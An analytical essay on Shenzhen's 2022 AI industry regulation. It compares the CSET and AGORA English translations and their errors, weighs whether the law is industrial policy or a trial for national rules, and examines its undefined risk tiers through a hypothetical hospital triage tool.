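# How outside analysts have translated and read Shenzhen's AI regulation

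## The regulation and its English translations

Shenzhen's AI regulation, the Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry (the Regulation), is a local law of the southern Chinese city where the technology companies Tencent and Huawei are based. The Standing Committee of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, the city's legislature, adopted it on 30 August 2022, and it took effect on 1 November 2022. City officials describe it as China's first law devoted to the AI industry. Most of its 73 articles concern research, data, computing power, land, talent and money, and ten deal with governance. There are two full English translations, which differ at several points that affect what the law requires.

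### A law made under special powers

Special economic zone legislation is local law made under powers that let Shenzhen experiment beyond what ordinary cities may do. In the Chinese text, which the Standing Committee published as *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), the opening article bases the Regulation on the "basic principles" (基本原则) of national laws and administrative regulations. This is less strict than requiring conformity with every provision of those laws, so the city can vary the details.

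The city also issued an official explanation of why it used zone legislation. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) included an English version in its 2022 translation, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen*. In October 2020 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a reform plan that required Shenzhen to take the lead in emerging fields, including AI and self-driving vehicles. City officials argue in the explanation that they needed to use zone legislation for "pilot trials in the AI field" to carry out the plan. They add that China had no national law specifically on the AI industry.

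The legislative process took fourteen months. Policymakers submitted a draft on 28 June 2021, according to China Briefing's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. A few days later, the Malaysian newspaper The Star highlighted two of the draft's aims in *Shenzhen, China’s Silicon Valley, plans to turbocharge local AI development* (2021): faster commercialisation of AI products and better access to public data. The Standing Committee opened the draft to public comment from 14 to 30 July, as China Justice Observer reported in *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

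The definition of AI changed before the regulation was adopted. China Justice Observer's summary of the draft defines AI as an ability "to research and develop the theories, methods, technologies, and applications" that simulate and extend human intelligence, which sounds more like a field of study than a technology. Article 2 of the adopted text defines it as the simulation, extension or expansion of human intelligence by computers or equipment under their control. Citations that take the definition from the 2021 coverage therefore use wording that Shenzhen dropped. The Standing Committee dated its announcement 5 September 2022 and posted the law on its website on 9 September, so a September date in a citation refers to publication.

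The Regulation has seven chapters. The first contains 12 general articles. The second covers basic research and technology (13 articles), the third covers industrial infrastructure such as data centres and public data (11), and the fourth covers application scenarios, the settings in which public bodies and firms use AI (10). The fifth, on promotion and assurance, has 16 articles and covers land, talent, finance and insurance. The sixth, on governance, includes Article 65 on an ethics committee and Article 66 on risk tiers. The seventh has a single article, which gives the date the Regulation takes effect.

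Article 6 makes the Municipal Bureau of Industry and Information Technology the main oversight department, but most of its tasks involve promoting the industry. It drafts the city's AI development plan for the government's approval (Article 7), publishes lists of problems for which the city wants AI solutions (Article 43) and reports annually on the plan's progress (Article 62). The same bureau also receives complaints about violations (Article 70). CSET translates one of the bureau's general duties as "supervising", but the Chinese verb, *ducu* (督促), is closer to "urging", and its object is the industry's development, not firms' conduct. Eighteen other city departments, including the police and the health authorities, handle AI within their own fields, as does the local cyberspace administration.

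### Who put it into English

Newspapers published the first English accounts of the regulation. On 7 September 2022 the city government's website carried Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022), a summary that opened with the permission to test low-risk products for which no national or local standard exists. Shenzhen Daily's *Sets of regulations take effect* (2022) followed on 2 November. South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China’s artificial intelligence hub* used "guideline" in its headline and "regulation" in the article. "Guideline" understates the regulation's legal force, because a zone regulation is binding law, even if many provisions in this one encourage action rather than require it.

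CSET's full translation is dated 7 December 2022. Etcetera Language Group, an outside contractor, translated the text, and Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, edited it. The translation is carefully annotated, with links to the Chinese source and an archived copy, Chinese characters in brackets after difficult terms, and footnotes on words that mislead in English. For example, Articles 24 and 55 encourage "social capital" to enter the industry. A footnote defines this as any funding from outside government budgets, including investment by state-owned enterprises and state-run banks. Without the note, a reader would probably take the term to mean private money. The most useful addition is the official explanation, which CSET translated under the title "Interpretation". CSET later translated subsidy measures from Qianhai, a development zone within Shenzhen, that cite the Regulation.

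The other full version is AGORA's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022). AGORA, short for AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is an online collection of AI laws and policies. Its home page, ETO's *AGORA*, names the Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project, as the operator, and CSET's data and analysis teams maintain the archive. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), the June 2026 release of the data, lists CSET and Purdue University as creators. Georgetown's CSET therefore offers two different English versions of the law.

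AGORA does not name a translator. The archive's staff or software are unlikely to have produced the English, since according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the archive takes document texts from official sources and uses a language model only to draft summaries. The translation most likely came from the city itself. The Shenzhen Justice Bureau publishes English versions of local laws, including the *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Digital Economy Industry* (2024), which the Standing Committee adopted on the same day as the AI Regulation. The English texts of the two laws share phrasing. Article 1 of each contains the words "in light of the actual needs of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone", and both mention the "municipal authorities of government service data administration", a phrase two translators are unlikely to have chosen independently.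 Their titles also follow the same pattern, but this is weaker evidence because China Justice Observer had already used that pattern for the draft in 2021. The city's role remains an inference, because no copy of the AI Regulation has been found on the bureau's own website.

The summary and dates on the AGORA page both need caution. According to a notice on the page, the summary is machine-generated and no AGORA editor has yet reviewed it. AGORA lists 5 September 2022 as the date of proposal and 1 November 2022 as the date of enactment, but the regulation was published on the first date and took effect on the second. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts a document as enacted once officials have approved it, even if it takes effect later, so the enactment date should be 30 August.

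Specialist translators of Chinese technology law seem not to have covered the Regulation. Web searches for its title return no version from China Law Translate, a website of Chinese laws in English, or from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. DigiChina's newsletter archive lists nothing on Shenzhen between January 2023 and May 2025, but that period begins two months after the law took effect, so an earlier piece could exist elsewhere on the project's website. DigiChina did translate national documents. CSET's footnotes to the official explanation cite DigiChina's English version of the State Council's 2017 AI development plan, and in April 2023 DigiChina translated the draft national rules on generative AI. Later that year it published *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a guest translation of a proposal by Chinese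 scholars for a national AI law. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, coordinated that translation, and Ben Murphy of CSET contributed to it. The few people who could have analysed the Shenzhen text closely in English knew one another's work and had turned to national policy.

Concordia AI's own survey of the field, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), leaves the Shenzhen Regulation out of its section on local government. That section covers policies on large models and artificial general intelligence from Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and other provinces. The survey is an update on developments since October 2023, so the omission is weak evidence of what Concordia AI thought of a law from 2022.

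### Where the wording changes the meaning

The two translations agree on most of the Regulation. The table sets out seven places where they part, next to the Chinese.

| Article | Chinese text, with a literal rendering | CSET | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 法律、行政法规的基本原则 (basic principles of laws and administrative regulations) | "relevant laws and administrative regulations" | "basic principles of relevant laws and administrative regulations" |
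| 5 | 统筹协调人工智能发展和安全工作 (plan and coordinate AI development and *anquan* work) | "coordinate AI development and security work" | "balance AI development and safety" |
| 33 | 去标识化 (de-identify) | "anonymize" | "shall be anonymous" |
| 38 | 公共企事业单位 (public enterprises and institutions) | "enterprises, and public institutions" | "public enterprises and institutions" |
| 41 | 可以 (may) give financial support | "shall provide financial support" | "may fund" |
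| 56 | 保险保障 (insurance cover) | "insurance guarantees" | "guarantee the safety" |
| 72 | 伦理安全规范审查 (review under ethics and *anquan* norms) | "review ethical and security norms" | "conduct ethical safety reviews" |

The clearest error is in Article 41, which says the bureau may (*keyi*, 可以) help firms pay for smarter production and newer equipment. CSET translates *keyi* as "shall", which turns this discretion into a duty. AGORA's translation of the article is correct. CSET's error seems to be a slip, since it translates the same word as "can" in Article 21. But it matters because an analyst who wants to show that Shenzhen bound itself to subsidise AI would naturally cite this sentence, and the obligation in it comes from the translation.

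CSET's translation of Article 72 misstates what has to be reviewed. The Chinese sentence has the form "with regard to X, carry out Y" (对……进行……), where X is the possible adverse effects of AI products and services on national interests, public safety, commercial order and individual rights. Organisations and individuals who work on AI therefore have to examine those effects against the norms and assess the risk. In CSET's English, they have to review the norms themselves, and its translation of the official explanation uses the same construction. AGORA's "ethical safety reviews" omits the word for norms but still describes the duty correctly. I think the error in Article 72 matters more than the one in Article 41, because the duty in Article 72 applies to everyone who researches or applies AI, whatever the risk tier.

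Article 5 is less clear-cut. The verb, *tongchou xietiao* (统筹协调), means to plan and coordinate as a whole, and CSET's "coordinate" stays close to it. "Balance" implies giving up some growth for safety or the reverse, which the Chinese verb does not. The city's translators seem to use the word habitually. In the Shenzhen Justice Bureau's version of the digital economy law, the government "shall balance safety and the development of the digital economy". The machine-generated summary on the AGORA page repeats "balance" in its first sentence, so a hurried reader will see it before any of the law.

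Some of the smaller errors also change obligations. Under Article 38, public bodies must be the first to use AI products and services. CSET's translation omits "public" before "enterprises", so private companies appear to share the duty. Article 33 concerns personal data that AI developers pass to others. The Chinese term means de-identification, which removes the details that point to a person but can leave them identifiable with the help of other information. CSET translates it as "anonymize", which is a stricter standard. Because of a grammatical error in AGORA's version, the organisations have to be anonymous instead of the data.

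Less visibly, both translations make statements of policy sound like commands. Chinese legislators mark a duty with *yingdang* (应当), "shall", but many sentences in the Regulation omit it. They open with a bare verb such as "encourage", "support" or "explore" and don't name anyone who must act. English needs a subject, so CSET supplied "we shall encourage", and AGORA's text has institutions that "shall be encouraged". As a result, a count of "shall" in the English overstates how much the Regulation requires.

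### Safety, security and *anquan*

The choice between "safety" and "security" is harder, because Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. Context makes the meaning clear in Article 44, which excludes from the city's product trials any field that involves national *anquan* or the personal *anquan* of citizens. Both translations use "national security" and "personal safety" there. In Article 5, *anquan* appears beside "development", and the context doesn't show which English word fits.

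Concordia AI explains that AI specialists writing in English distinguish safety, which is protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, from security, which is protection of the systems themselves against attack and compromise. The Chinese term AI *anquan* (人工智能安全) covers both, and some topics, such as a model's robustness to adversarial attack, belong to both anyway. Where the sense is ambiguous, Concordia AI writes "AI safety/security". Its newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*, for example, translates the AI article that China added to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 as calling for better "safety/security oversight". Under the same rule, Article 5 of the Regulation would refer to coordinating AI development and safety/security work, which is clumsy but adds no meaning to the Chinese.

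CSET and AGORA sometimes choose differently between "safety" and "security" in their translations. The testing platforms in Article 36 offer "security testing" in CSET's version and "safety testing" in AGORA's. AGORA always translates *lunli anquan guifan* (伦理安全规范), the phrase for the norms that AI firms must follow, as "ethical safety norms". CSET uses the same phrase in Article 12, but has "ethics and security norms" in Article 61 and both "ethical and security norms" and "ethical and safety norms" in Article 65. A reader of CSET's version could easily think the regulation refers to several sets of norms.

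Searching the English for "safety" is therefore a poor way to judge how much the Regulation deals with safety. Article 63 lists eight governance principles, one of which is the set phrase *anquan kekong* (安全可控), "secure and controllable" in CSET's version. AGORA's version splits the phrases into thirteen items and makes "safety" a separate principle. Article 56, on insurance, calls for the city to explore a compensation system that covers AI products along the whole chain. AGORA's version translates that cover as a guarantee of "the safety of AI products and services", which is not in the Chinese.

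## A law to promote industry or a test of national rules

Most analysts who mention the Regulation do so in passing, while describing how China governs AI as a whole. Some treat it as industrial policy, a way for one city to attract AI companies with money, land and data. Others treat it as a trial run for national rules. A law can be both, but the two readings lead to different expectations. If the Regulation is mainly industrial policy, it would impose few new duties on companies, and the city would have followed it with subsidies. If it is a trial, national officials would have studied the results, and some of its provisions would appear in national law.

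### Money in place of commands

The law firm Morrison Foerster states the industrial-policy reading most bluntly. Its guide to Chinese AI rules lists the Regulation beside a Shanghai one that took effect a month earlier, and describes such local regulations as "essentially strategic papers and action plans". The firm contrasts them with the national rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, which impose requirements on content moderation and cybersecurity. This is sensible advice for a company deciding what its lawyers must check, but it goes too far as a description of the law, because the duty of review in Article 72 binds companies and individuals, whereas an action plan binds nobody outside the government.

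Legal scholars have reached a similar view but pay closer attention to legal rank. In *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues treat local AI regulations as law that ranks below national statutes and State Council regulations. They find that these texts mostly repeat existing provisions and promote the regional industry "without introducing new legal norms". Their example is Shanghai. The judgment fits Shenzhen less well, because Shenzhen's permission to test low-risk products before any standard exists is a new norm, even if it helps companies.

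Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, make the fullest argument that local governments steer AI firms with money more than with commands. They examine the Chinese state as an investor in private AI companies, a regulator of them and a buyer of their products. They draw on company constitutions, procurement contracts, policy documents and press reports, with case studies of firms such as Tencent and Huawei. They acknowledge that public documents cannot show every channel of state influence, and they do not try to measure outcomes.

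Cheng and Lim begin their argument with ownership. They calculate that the state holds an average of 6.17% of the equity in the 15 companies the government has named "AI National Champions". Three of the 15 are based in Shenzhen. They find no state equity in Tencent or Huawei, and 13.43% in the insurer Ping An. (Their text says the state owns shares in only three of the champions, but their table shows five.) They argue that because the government does not own most of these companies, top-down administrative tools have limited effect, so local officials use subsidies, tax relief, land and investment funds instead. This argument is weakened by the fact that a government can bind companies it does not own, as the national rules on algorithms do.

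The account of why local officials spend is more convincing. The Communist Party judges them partly on growth and technological upgrading, and cities compete to be named national pilot zones. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the same rivalry after the national AI plan of 2017, when provinces and cities built research parks and offered generous subsidies to attract companies. Cheng and Lim cite annual budgets in Shenzhen of up to 500 million yuan (about US$69 million) for developing and training models, up to 100 million yuan for using them, and another 100 million yuan for applications in fields such as manufacturing.

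Outside analysts describe officials who hold back from enforcing rules. The delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021, when there were few national drone rules and the city's own guidelines were vague. The national aviation regulator gave its formal approval only in 2023.

The Regulation plays a small part in Cheng and Lim's paper. They cite it in a footnote, along with a 2024 city action plan, to support the statement that local governments offer incentives "rather than imposing restrictions". They explain that they are not analysing legal doctrine, which is fair, but they therefore pass over the Regulation's ten articles on governance, which would complicate that claim. The paper is good evidence of how Shenzhen treats AI firms, but it is a weak source on the contents of the city's AI law.

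A closer link between the Regulation and subsidies comes from Shenzhen Qianhai Management Bureau's *Certain Measures of the Qianhai Shenzhen-Hong Kong Modern Service Industry Cooperation Zone* (2024). The bureau, which runs the Qianhai development zone, gives as one of its purposes to "fulfill the requirements" of the Regulation and of a city action plan for 2023–2024. CSET's English version includes these offers:

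| What the bureau supports | Amount | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Office rent for AI companies new to the zone | 60 yuan per square metre a month, for 36 months | 3 million yuan a year per company |
| Growth in annual revenue | 0.1% of the increase | 5 million yuan |
| Computing centres that cost 100 million yuan or more | 5% of the previous year's investment | 20 million yuan per platform |
| Research on problems the bureau sets | up to 20% of research spending | 5 million yuan per project |
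| Release of a large AI model for a particular industry, with more than 10 market uses | 1 million yuan, once | none stated |
| Self-driving vehicles approved for commercial service | 200,000 yuan per vehicle | 10 million yuan per company |

No company can receive more than 30 million yuan (about US$4.2 million) a year in total. Some offers are smaller than they sound. For example, a company would have to add 5 billion yuan to its annual revenue to earn the full growth reward.

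Only one of the sixteen numbered clauses deals with oversight. In it, the bureau promises to support platforms that test and certify AI for safety risks and ethical problems. The bureau also plans to explore a regulatory sandbox, where firms can try products under relaxed supervision, and agreements that spare companies prosecution if they fix their compliance problems.

This supports the industrial-policy reading, although the Shenzhen Qianhai Management Bureau exists to draw companies into a development zone and would probably have written a list of subsidies under almost any AI law. CSET's introductory note calls the measures one example of what Chinese local governments do, often in competition with each other. The measures show how one district used the Regulation but offer little evidence of how the city government carried out the chapter on governance.

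### The case for a local trial

Shenzhen's officials presented the Regulation as an experiment. In the official explanation, they claim to be exploring "Chinese solutions" and cite the 2020 reform plan. A city that wants to use special legislative powers has good reason to describe a law this way, so the phrase is evidence of Shenzhen's ambitions more than of Beijing's intentions. The plan is better evidence of Beijing's intentions because it came from the central leadership.

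Outside observers expected Shenzhen's AI rules to have national influence from the beginning. In 2021, China Briefing, published by a consultancy for foreign investors, predicted that the city's AI policies "may prove influential in setting standards across the rest of China" because of its leading position in the industry. Policymakers had not yet released the full draft, so the forecast could not have been based on the design of the rules.

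In the fifth issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI argues more generally that China has a long tradition of trying policies locally before adopting them nationally, so AI policies from major hubs such as Shanghai and Guangdong "foreshadow possible national-level policies". Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng adds in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, that local policies move up if officials see them as successful.

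Ng also reports a speech by a senior official of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, who seemed to prefer flexible use of existing rules and local policy trials to an immediate national law. This is the best support for reading the regulation as a local experiment, since the NPC would pass any national law. But in Ng's account, the official was speaking of local trials in general.

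State media still describe local AI laws in these terms. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an October article in 瞭望, a news magazine of the state agency Xinhua, presents them as scouting the way (探路) for more forward-looking regulation of AI *anquan*. The article's keywords include Hangzhou, Guangzhou, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen, but not Shenzhen. Shenzhen's law may no longer be the first local AI law that comes to mind, though keywords are only a crude guide to this.

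Self-driving vehicles are a well-documented case of local rules preceding national ones. Wang and colleagues divide the history into three phases. Before 2018, the government mainly promoted research. Next, Beijing and then Shanghai wrote rules for tests on public roads, including who bears liability, while three national ministries issued their own testing rules in 2018. From 2021, national bodies turned to commercial use, with rules for trial passenger and freight services and a standard that defines levels of automation.

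Shenzhen has a separate law on intelligent and connected vehicles, in force since August 2022, which Wang and colleagues call China's first comprehensive legislation on autonomous vehicles. National ministries followed in November 2023 with a pilot programme to admit such vehicles to the market and the roads, and in December 2023 with safety guidelines for transport services.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the vehicle law "significantly influenced" what came later. They document the order of events but do not match clauses in the national texts to clauses in Shenzhen's, and they say the national testing rules of 2018 developed in parallel with the local ones. The sequence continued in August 2026, when national lawmakers took up a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border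 corruption* (2026).

Shenzhen's general AI rules may not be adopted nationally in the same way. Road trials produce results that a ministry can count. Wang and colleagues report that by August 2024 the authorities had issued over 16,000 test permits and designated more than 32,000 kilometres of road for testing. Vehicles also raise specific legal questions, such as who pays after a crash. The Regulation covers AI of every kind, and none of these analysts cites a comparable record of what companies or officials learned from it.

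National regulators wrote rules for AI services without waiting for Shenzhen. Their rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, eight months before the Regulation, followed by rules on synthetic media in January 2023 and generative AI in August 2023. Singer and Sheehan attribute the first two sets of rules to the Party's concern with controlling information, and the softening of the third to economic weakness and the need to catch up after ChatGPT. In their history, cities matter because they spend money on AI, and city rules play no part.

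However, an experiment need not be about restrictions. Cheng and Lim describe how Guizhou province began developing cloud computing in 2011 and attracted data centres with cheap electricity and land. The central government later made the province a big-data pilot zone, and by 2021 it was part of a national computing strategy. In this case, the central government took up a local industrial programme. Shenzhen's Regulation could succeed as a trial in the same way if other governments copied its support for industry but ignored its risk tiers.

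### Likenesses in Guangdong and Zhejiang

Guangdong, Shenzhen's province, is a natural place to look for imitation of the city's regulation. In November 2023 the provincial government issued a policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. Most of the policy concerns computing power, data and applications, as AI Safety in China reports, but it also proposes supervising AI applications in high-, medium- and low-risk tiers and giving early warning of catastrophes from AGI. Shenzhen had adopted risk tiers more than a year earlier.

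It is plausible that Shenzhen's law influenced Guangdong's policy, because provincial officials almost certainly knew about a law in their own technology capital. The risk tiers alone do not establish this, since many regulators sort AI by risk, including the European Union in its AI Act, and Guangdong's drafters could have taken the idea from any of them. Evidence of borrowing would be a citation, distinctive shared wording, or an official's account of how the province drafted its policy. Concordia AI reports none of these and does not trace the tiers to Shenzhen.

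The link is weaker still in Zhejiang, Alibaba's home province. The provincial government released an AI industry policy in January 2024, and the ninth issue of AI Safety in China groups it with "similar policies by Shenzhen and Shanghai from the fall of 2022". The three are alike mainly in covering the AI industry as a whole, whereas several policies from 2023 have large models or AGI in their titles. Zhejiang aims to have more than 3,000 AI companies and an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2027.

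Concordia AI matches a specific governance provision in Zhejiang with Shanghai rather than Shenzhen. Both Zhejiang and Shanghai raise the idea of a registration system and a negative list, which names the AI activities that need stricter control. If Zhejiang borrowed from either city, Shanghai is the more likely source.

### The national AI law in late 2026

China still had no dedicated national AI law in early November 2026, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted. The State Council had put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. According to Singer and Sheehan, the government then delayed a comprehensive law while it pushed for growth, and adjusted existing rules step by step. Changhao writes in the NPC Observer newsletter's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* that NPC committees gave no meaningful update in their reports for 2025.

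Officials spoke of the law more often in 2026. In March Zhao Leji, head of the NPC Standing Committee, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In May the State Council went further and added faster work on comprehensive AI legislation to its agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). A 3 November briefing by the National Development and Reform Commission, the national planning agency, led Caixin to report the same intention again.

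Despite the promise to move quickly on an AI law, none of these reports describes a bill before lawmakers. By comparison, lawmakers listed the road traffic revision among their priorities in May, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), and had a text before them by August. When the Standing Committee closed its next session on 6 November, it ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions no AI law among those it adopted.

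A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the Model AI Law, the proposal that DigiChina translated, and revised it twice by April 2024. In March 2024, other scholars, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a competing draft. Wang and colleagues compare the two. The Model Law would have a national AI authority oversee high-risk activities on a negative list and would require only registration for other activities. The competing draft has no such list and would let developers work without prior approval until officials designated a system as "critical AI", which would bring duties to assess risks and prepare for emergencies.

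Both drafts share features with the Regulation. The Model Law provides for an ethics committee, the rival draft promotes insurance for AI products, and both vary supervision with risk. But Wang and colleagues trace neither draft to Shenzhen, and Ng discusses both without mentioning the city. If the negative list came from a city at all, the evidence again points to Shanghai. None of these analysts presents a draft, drafting note or drafter's statement that cites the Regulation. Officials may have studied it without saying so publicly. An official bill, with the explanation that lawmakers receive with it, would be the first good chance to check.

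## What the risk tiers require in law

The Regulation sorts AI applications by risk in a single provision, Article 66, which is three short paragraphs long in the Standing Committee's Chinese text. City departments must supervise applications differently depending on their risk level, where they are used and how far their effects reach. High-risk applications are subject to prior assessment (*shiqian pinggu*, 事前评估) and risk warnings. Medium- and low-risk applications are subject to prior disclosure and later tracking. The article leaves the details to implementing measures from the city government and sets no deadline for them.

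### What Article 66 omits

The article doesn't define high, medium or low risk, or list the uses that belong in each tier. It also doesn't specify who assesses the risk. In both the Chinese and CSET's English translation, the applications themselves "shall adopt a regulatory model", with no person or office named. The word for "regulatory" (*jianguan*, 监管) suggests that officials do the assessing, but the city could also make companies assess themselves and check the results. Nothing in the article stops a company from launching a product that did badly in the assessment.

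"Disclosure beforehand" is just as open to interpretation, since a company could disclose to the regulator, its customers or the public. China's national algorithm registry shows how much a working disclosure rule has to specify. According to *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026), companies that file must give the algorithm's type, field of use, core logic and training data sources, along with a self-assessment report. Wang and colleagues add that providers must file before they offer the service, and that much of the information is public.

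Taken literally, Article 66 also applies very broadly. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) discusses an Australian government report that favours a risk-based approach partly because harmless systems, such as those that sort parcels, would escape extra rules. Shenzhen has no exempt tier, so a parcel-sorting system there would presumably count as low-risk and still be subject to disclosure and tracking. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted a filing for every sorting machine, so the implementing measures would probably have to exempt trivial uses.

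Article 66 sets no penalty, and the penalty clause in Article 72 doesn't clearly supply one. That clause applies to anyone who violates "the preceding paragraph" (前款规定), which lists seven kinds of prohibited conduct, including invading privacy, discriminating by race or sex, and offering products that harm people's health. The duty to review products and assess their risks is in the paragraph before that list, so on a plain reading the clause doesn't cover a company that skips the assessment.

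An official could try to penalize that company under the seventh item on the list, which covers any other breach of laws or ethical norms. But the clause creates no new fine. It refers offenders to the Civil Code and to laws on national security, personal information and consumer protection, so they face only what those laws already provide.

The implementing measures could add only light penalties. The city government's draft legislative procedure, *深圳市人民政府立法工作规程（试行）*, recognises city rules made under authority delegated by a special economic zone regulation, and Article 66 of the AI regulation delegates such authority. China's Administrative Penalty Law limits the penalties that rules of that rank can create to warnings, public criticism and capped fines.

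### Low risk as a permission

Article 44 is the only article in the Regulation that puts a risk tier to concrete use, and it does so to loosen control. It allows companies to test or pilot a low-risk AI product that has no national or local standard, if the product meets advanced international standards. The article excludes fields that involve national security, the public interest or the personal safety of citizens.

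Article 66 treats medium- and low-risk applications the same, so applying it depends on the boundary between medium and high risk. Article 44 permits trials only of low-risk products, so it depends instead on the boundary between low and medium risk. The official explanation, in CSET's translation, says the trials are "on the basis of graded and categorized supervision". That implies a working system of tiers, although Article 44 doesn't require one to be in place before trials begin.

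The requirement to meet international standards is also hard to apply. A product too new for any Chinese standard may be too new for a foreign one, and the article doesn't specify which foreign standards count. Officials could decide this case by case, but a company would then depend on their judgement of both the standard and the risk.

Robo-advisers, automated services that recommend investments, show what can go wrong when permission comes well before the rules. Wang and colleagues describe how these services spread in China from 2014 under lax regulation. After frequent failures from 2016, regulators tightened the requirements and eventually shut down nearly all the services that independent companies ran. Article 44 is more cautious because it permits only low-risk products and keeps them out of sensitive fields, but these limits depend on someone deciding what counts as low-risk.

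### The search for the implementing measures

When the Standing Committee adopted the Regulation, the South China Morning Post reported that the city government planned to define the three risk levels. Six Chinese-language web searches in early December 2026 returned pages from city government sites but no implementing measures. Such measures may still exist, because the search index lags by months and the searches did not cover news reports.

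Most of the search results were about funding. They included the Qianhai subsidy measures and the municipal industry bureau's 2026 rules for AI project subsidies. The bureau's rules use the Regulation's definition of AI word for word and set out how it handles funding applications, with expert review, a special audit, on-site checks and public notice of the results. Article 66 has no comparable procedure for high-risk products.

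The city government's gazette records that in May 2026 the Standing Committee amended another of the city's technology laws, the regulation on intelligent and connected vehicles, with effect from 1 July. Four years is a long time for implementing measures to take. China's Legislation Law gives state bodies one year to write the supporting rules that a national statute expressly calls for. That deadline doesn't bind a city carrying out its own regulation, but it is a fair indication of what Chinese lawmakers consider reasonable.

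### A framework or an empty delegation

Lawyers could defend the tiers as a real risk-based framework. The sentences on high-risk and lower-risk applications use *yingdang* ("shall"), so they state duties. Officials have three factors to weigh, and the conduct prohibited in Article 72 works much like a top tier of banned uses. It is also normal to leave details for later. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) expects later, sector-specific regulation to fill in duties under the EU's AI Act too. Shenzhen's officials wrote in the official explanation that they wanted to keep "sufficient flexibility and space for industrial development".

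The comparison with Europe is weak because the EU set the main categories of high-risk use in the Act itself and left later rules to refine them, while Shenzhen delegated the classification. A company can usually work out its product's tier by reading the EU Act, but not by reading Article 66.

Academic lawyers have mostly discussed tiers with a national law in mind, and the searches found no article devoted to Shenzhen's. Their work still gives some support to the view that Article 66 is an empty delegation. *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* (2024), a Chinese article on tiered governance published two years after Shenzhen adopted its tiers, finds that the idea has taken initial shape in China but that specific rules have yet to be designed. The article recommends a dedicated national law that would grade AI in proportion to its risks and attach duties and liability to each grade. It also recommends a regulatory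 sandbox, which is similar in purpose to Article 44.

In *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) find five problems in China's AI legislation, including uncertainty about who regulates and rigid methods of regulation. Article 66 of Shenzhen's regulation is less rigid because it tells officials to consider the setting as well as the risk, but it does nothing to clarify who regulates.

Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), of Peking University's law school, contrast the EU's "paternalistic" control with a "partner-type" regulation (伴侣型监管) that they find in China and Britain, using local experiments as one point of comparison. If regulators are supposed to work as partners, loosely drawn tiers can be read more sympathetically, because they leave room for officials and companies to learn together. But a company would still need to know whether it has to do an assessment before launch, and it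 can learn little from other companies' cases if nobody publishes them.

The criticism of emptiness applies better to Article 66 than to the governance chapter as a whole. Articles 71 and 72 impose duties that don't depend on the tiers, and Article 66 authorises departments to treat risky applications differently even before any measures are issued. But without the measures, it is unclear how a company could comply with Article 66 or break it. AGORA's machine-generated summary describes the Regulation as implementing tiered risk assessment, but it would be more accurate to say that the Regulation authorises it.

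### A triage tool in a Shenzhen hospital

Suppose a public hospital in Shenzhen wants emergency department software that uses patients' symptoms and vital signs to rank how urgently each needs a doctor. A nurse can overrule the ranking. If the software misclassifies a heart attack as indigestion, the patient may wait too long.

Article 44 almost certainly doesn't permit the hospital to run a trial, because triage involves patients' personal safety and the article excludes fields of that kind even for low-risk products. The drafting history supports this reading. According to China Briefing, the 2021 draft would have let healthcare institutions test low-risk AI to a limited extent, and the South China Morning Post reported that lawmakers deleted a fast-track review for trials of medical AI. The text is less clear about milder tools, such as software that only directs outpatients to the right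 clinic. These tools are also in healthcare, but the article doesn't specify whether "fields" means whole sectors or particular uses.

Exclusion from Article 44 doesn't mean the tool is banned. Article 46 encourages hospitals to use AI for assisted decision-making, and Article 38 requires public institutions to be early adopters. Article 46 also lets the authorities accept test reports on medical devices from approved outside laboratories, which implies that ordinary device registration continues. If the software counts as a medical device, registration will probably involve closer scrutiny than anything in the Regulation.

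Under Article 66 the tool looks high-risk because of the setting and the harm an error could do. Its developer could argue that the risk is medium because a nurse makes the final decision. The regulation has no test for choosing between these classifications. If the tool is high-risk, somebody must assess it before use, but the regulation doesn't specify who. The assessor could be the developer, the hospital, the health authority, the industry bureau or one of the testing platforms the city is to promote under Article 36. It is also unclear who should issue a risk warning, or to whom.

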